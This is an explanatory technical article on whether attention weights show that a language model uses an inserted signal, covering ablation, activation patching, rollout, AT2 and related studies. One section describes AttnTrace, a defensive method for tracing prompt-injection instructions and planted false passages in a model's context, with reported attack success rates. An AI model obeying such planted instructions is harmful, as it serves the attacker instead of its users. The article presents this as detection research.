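# Attention weights as a measure of how much a language model uses an intervened signal

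## What attention weights record and what it means to use a signal

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, computes as it processes text. For each position in the text, they set the proportions in which the model combines information from the positions available to it. Researchers often treat these weights as a record of what the model relied on because they are easy to extract, lie between 0 and 1, and correspond to words a person can read.

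The habit matters most in experiments that add something to a model. An intervened signal is content that an experimenter adds to or changes in a model's input or internal state to see whether the model uses it. For example, a researcher might insert a message into a prompt, or a vector into the model's internal state. The question is whether high attention weights on the signal show that the model used it.

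*Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) is a typical case. Sun and Kok added sentences such as "I think the answer is (B)" to two-option questions and compared the answers with those to the plain questions. On a task about the plausibility of sports statements, this suggestion lowered the Mistral model's accuracy from 74.8% to 60.6%. For one example prompt, they then summed the attention from the last token to every "B", averaged over the heads of the last layer. The sum rose from 0.0007 to 0.0231 in Mistral and from 0.011 to 0.020 in a second model, Vicuna. They concluded that the extra attention probably contributed to the wrong answer.

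The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the added sentence influenced the answers, and much stronger evidence than the attention figures. The added sentence contains a "B", so the second sum covers one more token than the first and would tend to be larger even if the model ignored the suggestion. The conclusions such a figure can support depend on what the model does with a weight after computing it.

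### From tokens to an attention weight

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. The model turns every token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

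$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the original token's vector, and the other terms are what the layers have added to it. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an "unembedding" vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the logits, the scores the model uses to pick the next token.

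The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel. In a model that generates text, a head at position $i$ takes its input from position $i$ and earlier positions, and adds its output to the residual stream at $i$, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

The calculation inside a head goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies it by learned matrices to obtain a query $q_j = W_Q x_j$, a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. It scores each visible position by how well that position's key matches the query at $i$, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

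$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The number $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training. The attention weight is $a_{ij}$. With the weights in hand, the head mixes the value vectors and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

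Vaswani and colleagues stop a head from attending to a position by setting that position's score to minus infinity before the softmax. The position's weight is then exactly zero, and the weights of the remaining positions sum to one.

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, so each weight is a share of the total. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, and a signal's weight can rise merely because competing text became shorter or matched the query less well. The weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. This constraint bears on attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

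An attention head's value vectors play no part in setting its weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) centre their account of attention on this separation. The positions a head moves information from are independent of what information it moves. They illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, holding the attention weights from the first run fixed on the second. In the small attention-only models they studied, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

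### The weight is one factor of two

Because matrix multiplication is linear, the output matrix can move inside the sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (W_O v_j)$$

Position $j$ therefore adds its weight times its projected value, $a_{ij} W_O v_j$, to the residual stream at $i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this form to argue that an analysis of weights alone leaves out the projected value. A position with a large weight adds almost nothing if its projected value is tiny.

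They measured how much the omission matters in BERT-base, an older language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of the projected value typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so two positions with equal weights could add vectors whose lengths differed thirteenfold. For the separator token that BERT inserts between passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the projected value tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

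Length is still only part of the matter, since a long vector may point in a direction that has no bearing on the answer. To measure a contribution to one particular answer $t$, one takes the dot product with that token's unembedding vector $u_t$, a step that *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applies to the output of whole heads. For a single position it gives

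$$\text{direct contribution of } j \text{ to } t = a_{ij} \times \left(u_t \cdot W_O v_j\right)$$

up to a rescaling that the model applies before computing the logits. The word "direct" is a real restriction. Later layers take the head's output as part of their own input, and it can change their queries, keys and values, so the total effect of a position may be larger or smaller than this product, or have the opposite sign.

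### A two-token example

Suppose an attention head can see only two positions, A and B. A has weight 0.9, and its projected value would add 0.1 to the score of one answer if its weight were 1. B has weight 0.1, and its projected value would add 5 on the same basis. The head's direct contribution to the score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59.

| Condition | Weight on A | Weight on B | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
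| Nothing changed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| A's value set to zero | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| A masked before the softmax | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| B masked before the softmax | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

B contributes 0.50 to the score, about 85% of the total, and A contributes only 0.09, even though A would seem nine times as important as B from the weights alone. Zeroing A's value confirms its small contribution, because the score falls by only 0.09.

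Masking A has a very different effect. The softmax reassigns all of A's weight to B, and the score jumps to 5.0. A's presence had kept weight away from B, but its content had not suppressed the answer. An experimenter who saw only the jump might wrongly conclude that A had been strongly suppressing the answer. In general, masking a position with weight $a$ and value contribution $c$ changes a head's score $S$ by $\frac{a}{1-a}(S - c)$. The change depends on how $c$ compares with $S$, the weighted average of the contributions the head was mixing, and it grows steeply as $a$ approaches 1.

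With the weights held fixed, an attention weight measures how strongly the head's output would respond to a change in what a position supplies. In the example, suppose new content at A raises its value contribution from 0.1 to 1.1 and leaves the weights alone. The score rises by 0.9, while the same change at B would raise it by only 0.1. This potential influence does not show whether the position's present content makes any difference. New content usually changes the key as well as the value, so in a real model the weights would shift too.

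### The forms an intervened signal can take

Researchers put signals into models in four main ways, and the meaning of an attention weight differs between them.

- Inserted text. The experimenter adds words to the prompt or in the middle of a conversation, as Sun and Kok did. The words become ordinary tokens with positions of their own.
- Learned prefix or latent tokens. The experimenter inserts vectors that correspond to no word. Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, turned spatial relations between regions of an image into four such vectors and placed them after the image in the input of a vision-language model.
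- A vector added to the residual stream. Such a "steering vector" changes the internal state at existing positions, usually in a direction that researchers associate with some concept.
- A bias added to attention scores. The experimenter adds a number $b$ to chosen scores $s_{ij}$, which multiplies the weight of those positions by $e^b$ relative to positions without a bias.

The first two forms create slots, which are positions reserved for the signal. The attention mass on the signal is the sum of the attention weights on these slots. A steering vector has no slot of its own, so the weight on a steered position covers the original token and the added vector together. The vector may also change that weight simply by changing the key. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers injected concept vectors and checked whether the model detected them.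 Attention to the injected positions rose with injection strength, and it rose similarly for the 20 concepts the model detected most often and the 20 it detected least often.

When an experimenter adds a bias to the attention scores, the bias directly changes the attention weights. A shift in the weights then confirms that the intervention took place but does not show what effect it had. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), a bias towards function words and similar tokens moved 16 to 24% of the attention mass as intended, but performance did not improve in three of the four models, and the net effect in the fourth was about zero.

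### What counts as use

A model uses a signal when its output depends on the signal's content. Let $P(y \mid x, s)$ be the probability of output $y$ when the slots contain $s$ and the rest of the input is $x$. The model uses the signal if $P(y \mid x, s)$ differs from $P(y \mid x, s')$, where other content $s'$ replaces $s$ and everything else stays the same.

Almost any change to a prompt slightly shifts some probability, so a claim that a model uses a signal must specify which outcome changes and by how much. Philosophers have a similar requirement for saying that a network represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 "Use Criterion", under which the system must use the information in its internal state to perform a specified task. Using a signal doesn't necessarily help a model. The suggested answers in Sun and Kok's prompts made the models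 less accurate, which could happen only because the models used them.

A signal can draw more attention than another yet be used less in this sense. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a command-line tool that always failed. Once the model had made at least five attempts and its uncertainty had risen, they inserted a message. A friendly first-person message told the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. The model then abandoned 36% of 50 tasks, against 8% with no message. A version with the same words in scrambled order left the rate at 8% but drew more attention, averaging 0.55 against 0.43 for the coherent message. The attention figures come from one layer and from the 36 tasks in which every message was delivered, but the ordering was very consistent.

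People also mistake decodability for use. A signal is decodable if a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can recover it. In the same experiment, Santana and Vico trained eight emotion probes on short stories and applied them during the tasks. An impersonal rewording of the friendly message ("The option to stop is available") shifted the outputs of seven of the eight probes much as the original did, but the model abandoned only 14% of tasks. With 50 tasks, that rate is hard to distinguish from the 8% baseline.

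The model appears to have made some use of the impersonal message. When it gave up, its closing remarks referred to the system notice, and its uncertainty about the next token fell during the episode as it did with the friendly version. The message's content affected some outputs but had little or no effect on the decision to stop. As Santana and Vico acknowledge, the two messages also differed in how directly they gave permission, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the friendly tone.

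In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the information a probe can decode from it. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true, split the model's internal state into thousands of component features, and removed some of them. Some features mattered both to the probe and, by a gradient estimate, to the model's own answer. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing 16 features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%, even though removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than removing the shared ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a related gap in Qwen3 14B, where a concept's category could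 often be decoded, but changing the corresponding directions only weakly controlled the words the model predicted.

Finally, a signal can occupy a slot without contributing any content. Farazi and colleagues found that their inserted slots drew roughly 40 times the attention that an even spread would give them, whether or not the slots held anything. Empty slots can also change behaviour. In several of their designs, zero-filled slots lowered accuracy on questions about relations by 2 to 5 percentage points compared with removing the slots. A difference between a model with slots and a model without them may therefore reflect the extra positions, so careful experiments distinguish a zeroed control, an absent control and a swapped control, which holds real content from a different example. In an extreme case, *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted ten random vectors, drawn afresh for each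 of 500 mathematics problems. A model may respond to such vectors, but they contain no information about the problem.

### Ablation and activation patching

Whether a model uses a signal depends on what would happen if the signal were changed, so tests of use involve making a change. Ablation removes or neutralises part of the input or the model to see what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common versions for attention heads. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which lowers the risk of creating an internal state that never occurs in normal operation. In the two-token example, zeroing A's value lowered the score but masking A raised it, so "removing A" is an incomplete description of an ablation.

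Researchers can also ablate each head and compare the effect with its attention weights. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports this comparison for a model whose input contains special marker tokens, along with a name and a description for each marker. Across 448 heads, the attention mass from markers to their own names had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the effect of ablating the head. Attention predicted which heads mattered poorly, although it predicted which layers mattered fairly well.

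Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another run and measures the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which uses a clean run that gives the right answer and a corrupted run in which a small change to the input leads to a wrong one. The experimenter copies one state at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks whether the model recovers the right answer. For an intervened signal, the two runs can hold different content in the same slots to keep the number of positions constant.

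According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a state is sufficient for the behaviour if copying it from the clean run into the corrupted one restores the answer, and necessary if replacing it in the clean run with the corrupted state destroys the answer. The two tests can give different results. If a model holds the content of a signal in two places and either is enough, corrupting one place in the clean run doesn't change the answer, but restoring one place in the corrupted run brings it back.

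## How to measure attention to an inserted signal

Researchers often look at attention weights first because the weights come from a model run they have already made, whereas every ablation or patch requires another run. The figure they report depends on which positions, heads and layers they include, and it means little without a baseline.

### Attention mass and the chance level

The measurement has seven steps.

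1. Choose the reading positions, from which to measure attention. For a one-token answer, use the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the answer there. For a longer answer, use every position from which the model predicts an answer token.
2. List the signal positions. These are the slots alone, without surrounding labels or punctuation.
3. Choose the layers and heads before looking at the results. Use all of them unless separate data give a reason to pick a few.
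4. At each reading position in each head, add up the weights on the signal positions.
5. Average these sums over heads, layers and reading positions to get the attention mass.
6. Divide by the chance level.
7. Repeat on the same inputs with empty slots (the zeroed control).

In symbols, let $R$ be the reading positions, $S$ the signal positions, $H$ the chosen heads across all chosen layers, and $n_i$ the number of positions visible from position $i$. If the signal comes before all the reading positions, the attention mass $M$ and the chance level $C$ are

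$$M = \frac{1}{|R|\,|H|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{h \in H}\sum_{j \in S} a^{h}_{ij}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\frac{|S|}{n_i}$$

Above-chance attention to inserted tokens doesn't by itself show that the model uses the signal, because the slots can draw attention even when they are empty. Suppose 8 inserted tokens sit among 400 visible positions, so their chance level is 8/400, or 2%. If they receive 10% of the attention, that is five times chance. But if the same slots receive 9% when they hold zero vectors, the content accounts for only one percentage point. That point is a net figure, since real content may draw more attention in some heads and less in others. A gap this small between filled and empty slots does occur in practice, as in the vision-language model of Farazi and colleagues.

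Inserted words have no obvious empty version. Unrelated text with the same number of tokens can substitute for zero vectors, although it has its own content.

A chance level also shows how much the extra "B" in Sun and Kok's prompts could matter. If the plain prompt contained a single "B", the extra one roughly doubled the chance level, which is enough to explain the rise in Vicuna but not the thirtyfold rise in Mistral.

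### Context length, position and averaging over heads

Attention mass falls as the context grows, even if the model's preference for the signal stays the same. Suppose that every signal token's score exceeds every other token's score by a fixed amount, just enough to give 8 tokens 10% of the attention among 400. The softmax formula then gives these figures for other lengths:

| Visible positions | Chance level | Attention mass | Times chance |
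|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 58% | 2.9 |
| 400 | 2% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.4 |

The signal looks weak in the long context when measured by raw mass, and weak in the short context when measured by the ratio, which cannot exceed 5 there. Dividing odds instead of shares removes the problem in this idealised case. The quantity $\frac{M/(1-M)}{C/(1-C)}$ is 5.4 in every row because it equals $e^b$, where $b$ is the signal's advantage in score. Real heads behave less uniformly, so comparing conditions of equal length is safer.

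In a causal model, every later position can attend to the first token, but only a few can attend to a token near the end. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, warned that this biases attention scores towards early tokens, and advised normalising by what each position can attend to. Using $n_i$ in the chance level does this. It does not correct for learned biases, such as attention sinks, so the signal should stay in the same position across conditions. Repeating the comparison with the signal in several positions shows whether the result depends on where the signal is placed.

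Averaging over heads can almost completely hide one head's attention to the signal. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, suppose one head puts 90% of its attention on the signal and the other 1,023 heads stay at a chance level of 2%. The average is 2.09%, barely above chance. Reporting a single head, on the other hand, can miss a signal that many heads use. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested heads one at a time and concluded that many heads together carry image information to the text. The spread across heads is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

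Selecting the heads with the highest scores and reporting those same scores exaggerates the result, since some of a thousand heads will score high by luck. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) avoids this for ablation effects by selecting heads on one set of problems and measuring them on another, a method that works equally well for attention. It selected five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads using one set of copying problems and tested them on a second set. Ablating these heads had a larger average effect than ablating random heads or heads matched by layer (p = 0.001 for each comparison, from 1,000 draws). The evidence that the heads were specific to the copying task was not robust.

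### Norm-weighted attention, rollout and flow

An early improvement on raw weights brought the value vector back in. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the vector that position $j$ actually adds, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. For several heads, they add the vectors before taking the length, because vectors from different heads can cancel. The same approach extends to a signal with several slots:

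$$N_i = \Big\lVert \sum_{h \in H}\sum_{j \in S} a^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_O v^{h}_j \Big\rVert$$

with all the heads in $H$ taken from one layer.

Like the separator token, punctuation in BERT received large attention weights but contributed little. Common words also had shorter projected value vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of this vector, but only 0.06 with the word's attention weight.

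Kobayashi and colleagues then tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. They compared the source word each English word drew on most with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++, a conventional alignment program. These results are for the English word the model took as input. For the word it was about to output, the error rate was 83% in the layer with the longest vectors and 41.4% in the best layer, so vector length is a poor guide to which layer matters. The test measured agreement with human alignments, which is different from influence on the output.

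Norm-weighting still looks at one layer at a time. By the later layers, a position's vector holds information from many tokens, so attention to that position is no longer attention to the word originally there. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both start by averaging each layer's heads into one matrix $W_\ell$ and mixing it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's vector forward:

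$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad \tilde{A}_\ell = A_\ell\, \tilde{A}_{\ell-1}$$

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted attention matrices $\tilde{A}_\ell$ across layers. This multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to a later position, then sums over the paths. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow between the same two points. A path with adjusted weights of 0.1 and 0.25 contributes 0.025 to rollout, but it can carry up to 0.1 in attention flow, which is limited by the path's smallest capacity.

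Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this ablation effect was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so most of the gain came from tracing attention back to the input tokens. They also tested DistilBERT, a larger model, on sentiment, but compared the scores with gradients instead of ablation effects. All three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

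Attention rollout did poorly in later tests on language models that generate text. When *AtMan* (2023) used it to find the relevant passage for a question, average precision was 23.1%, against 73.7% for the paper's own method of suppressing attention to parts of the input. *AtMan* also found attention flow too computationally demanding to run on large models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, ran a similar test of rollout on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions. On a scale where perfect ranking of the answer's tokens scores 1, rollout got 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.565 for AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network.

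Lan and colleagues attribute rollout's poor result to its summing of weak contributions over a huge number of paths, which blurs the result. Their score also uses only attention weights, but it reached 0.601 by taking the strongest head in each layer and giving higher scores to tokens that stayed prominent throughout. Rollout's poor result therefore comes partly from how it combines the weights. Rollout also leaves out value vectors and feed-forward layers and gives the residual stream a fixed share of one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for propagation within rollout's approximation, and makes no claim about how the model's internal states evolve.

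### AT2 and the effect of ablation

Simple averaging treats all heads as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead presents AT2, a method that learns a coefficient for each head so that a weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of removing part of the text.

In one of their motivating examples, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, used a report of an American football game to answer a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. While it generated the answer, one attention head in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the distances the answer mentions. A head in layer 6 gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

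AT2 divides the input into sources, which may be tokens, sentences or passages. For a source $s$ and a response $Y$, it computes the attention mass in each head $h$ of each layer $\ell$ and combines these masses into a score:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} a^{\ell h}_{yj}, \qquad \tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $y$ runs over the response tokens as the model generates them. Training starts with every coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ equal, which makes the initial score ordinary averaged attention.

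To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to a random half of the tokens in the context and record how probable the original response remains. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. AT2 predicts the effect of each ablation by summing the scores of the tokens left in place. The researchers then adjust the coefficients so that predicted and actual effects correlate as strongly as possible, leaving the language model unchanged.

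Because the training rewards correlation, the scores have no natural unit. They can rank a signal above everything else in a prompt, but they do not show how many percentage points the probability of the answer would fall if the signal were removed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 400 examples from each of six datasets. One measure, the top-5 drop, is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects over many random ablations. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method on both measures. It was about as accurate as fitting a new predictor for every example, which takes at least 32 extra runs of the model per example.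 AT2 did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task in question.

The training takes about 64,000 forward passes and is done only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast attention software such as FlashAttention does not store.

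Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They predicted how blocking a region of the image would change the probability of each reasoning step. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, these were the averages over five kinds of task:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
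| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores reach 0.31 rather than zero, probably because keeping more regions raises both the predicted total and the actual probability. Averaged attention does only a little better. With one learned number per head, attention weights match a method that takes about a hundred times as long. Training took around 4.5 hours on one GPU.

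### AttnTrace and planted text

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, offers another test of attention scores, because the experimenter knows which passages were inserted. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) used attention to find such passages after an attack had succeeded. It started from attention averaged over all heads, layers and output tokens, and corrected two faults in that average.

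Most of the attention on a passage falls on a few tokens, often full stops, and averaging over the whole passage dilutes it. So AttnTrace averages the attention on only the $K$ tokens that receive the most, where $K$ is usually five. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about a sentence at these punctuation marks. If they are right, punctuation may carry much more information in Llama than Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT.

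The other fault appears when several passages push the model towards the same output. They compete for the same attention, so each one looks less important. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, none can receive more than $1/m$ of a head's attention, however influential they are together. AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and adds up a passage's scores over the subsets that contain it:

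$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[t \in C_b]\; e_b(t)$$

Here $B$ is the number of subsets, $C_b$ is one of them, and $e_b(t)$ is the top-$K$ average for passage $t$ within it.

Wang and colleagues used each method to pick five passages and counted how many of them the attacker had planted. The table gives the fraction correct for Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker inserted one instruction five times in the first three datasets and five passages of false information in the others.

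| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

AT2's learned coefficients did better than plain averaging on planted instructions but worse on planted facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the important heads may differ between tasks and that competition between passages may also have contributed.

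Attention scores higher than ablation in the last row, but the table counts the planted passages each method found and does not measure what each passage contributed on its own. Ablation can score lower here because removing one of five passages that say much the same thing changes little, since the other four still produce the output. A separate test measured the effect on the outcome. With three copies of an instruction planted in the MuSiQue texts, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, and removing the five passages AttnTrace identified cut this to 1%.

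AttnTrace also works on models whose weights are secret. Wang and colleagues used Llama's attention to trace attacks on GPT-5, and removing the passages this identified cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention weights were useful because they predicted which passages would influence a language model, even though they cannot be a record of what GPT-5 computed.

### A stress test in long contexts

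*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a "needle in a haystack" test to evaluate seven methods of scoring input tokens, including rollout, AtMan, AT2 and two based on gradients. The researchers hid a sentence giving an invented password in a long stretch of irrelevant text, asked the model for the password, and checked that it answered correctly. They then measured each method's hit ratio, the share of its total score that fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

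Every method gave most of its score to the irrelevant text, especially punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". AT2 was generally the best of the existing methods, but on Mistral-7B its hit ratio fell from 20.4% with 1,000 tokens of context to 5.6% with 10,000. Zhang and colleagues interpret such results as a collapse in long contexts.

But the hit ratio expected by chance also falls as the context grows. Spreading the score evenly would give 7.2% in the shorter context and 0.72% in the longer one, so AT2 rose from 2.8 times chance to 7.8 times chance. The lower hit ratio shows that more of the score is noise in the longer context, but the ratio to chance is a better measure of whether AT2 still singles out the right tokens. The test also assumes, without checking by ablation, that the irrelevant text has no effect on the probability of the answer.

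Another experiment in the same work suggests that the ranking stays useful despite the noise. Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents, then asked Qwen3-14B questions about the documents. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 81.2% with AT2 scores and 45.5% with uninformative scores. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 56.0% with AT2 scores, 3.6% with uninformative scores, and 65.1% with their own method, which learns how much extra attention each token needs to make the answer more likely.

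Gradients offer a way to estimate influence without relying on attention weights. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how far a small change to an input vector $x_t$ can move the model's final vector $y$ in a chosen direction $u$:

$$\text{influence}_t = \left\lVert u^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

If $u$ is the unembedding vector of the answer, this is the sensitivity of the answer's logit. The calculation takes one backward pass and covers every route through the network, including value vectors and feed-forward layers. It also works for inserted vectors that don't correspond to any word.

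Liu and colleagues checked the scores by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. On a word-prediction test with the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, their summary measure of this fall was 1.30 for this version, 1.28 for an older gradient method and 0.26 for random tokens. The advantage over the older method is slight. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input, so it may misjudge the effect of removing a signal altogether. Liu and colleagues also found raised scores for early tokens, which they attribute to attention sinks.

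### Applying a calibrated score to a new signal

The strongest case for using attention weights is that they can predict the results of ablations with little compute. After running the ablations once, a researcher can use the weights, which the model computes anyway, to estimate what removing a piece of new text would do. This does not require attention to faithfully describe the model's computation.

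Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that an attention pattern can predict a behaviour without supporting it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well: either the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, or the brackets nest properly. Models with a head whose attention picked out the places where nesting broke down usually applied the nesting rule to new strings on which the two rules disagreed. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule.

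Li and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the effects of ablating a head on familiar strings and on unfamiliar ones. An inserted signal is often unfamiliar in the same way. AT2's coefficient for a head reflects the average effect of a unit of attention in that head over the ordinary text AT2 was trained on. A learned prefix or an injected vector can supply value vectors unlike those of any word, and that average may then be a very poor estimate of the signal's effect. Training the model to read the signal may also change what the heads do.

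AT2 doesn't use the value vectors, so it gives two signals the same score whenever they receive the same attention in every head. In the 8-slot example, suppose the zeroed slots' 9% of attention is spread over the heads in the same proportions as the real content's 10%. AT2 would then give the zeroed slots nine-tenths of the real signal's score, even if the content decided the answer. Part of the problem is that AT2 is calibrated by blocking attention, which removes a slot and its content together. To predict the effect of the content alone, it would have to be calibrated with swapped controls, which put other content in the same slots.

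The scores also treat the effects of different sources as additive, so, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, the scores miss interactions, such as when an inserted hint matters only in combination with a particular sentence in the prompt.

Before using a calibrated attention score on a new signal, an experimenter needs to swap or ablate that signal on a sample of inputs and compare the score's predictions with the measured effects. Those runs already measure how much the model uses the signal on the sample, so attention scores save work only on further inputs of the same kind.

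## Why a signal can receive much attention and have little effect

A signal can receive much attention and have little effect because its position draws attention for reasons unrelated to its content, or because an attention head moves content that never affects the answer. Four mechanisms can cause this, each with a different symptom: attention sinks, value vectors that are small or cancel out, head outputs that later layers do not respond to, and unusual wording.

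### Attention sinks

Xiao and colleagues (StreamingLLM, 2023) reported that a few tokens, usually at the start of a text, receive a disproportionate share of attention across many layers and heads, although they carry little meaning. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises their explanation. A head's weights must sum to 1, so it has to assign attention even when no position matches the query well. Early tokens tend to receive this attention because every later position can attend to them.

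Some heads are active only on certain inputs and otherwise attend mostly to a sink token, so their attention to the sink is highest when they contribute least. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two such heads that earlier researchers documented. One, in Gemma 7B, becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, spreads its attention widely when the input is computer code but puts nearly all of it on the first token when the input is Wikipedia text.

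An inserted signal can itself become an attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) trained models on text with a fixed token always in the same place. When that place was near the beginning, the token drew attention away from the first position. A learned prefix resembles such a token because it often sits near the start and holds the same vectors in every training example.

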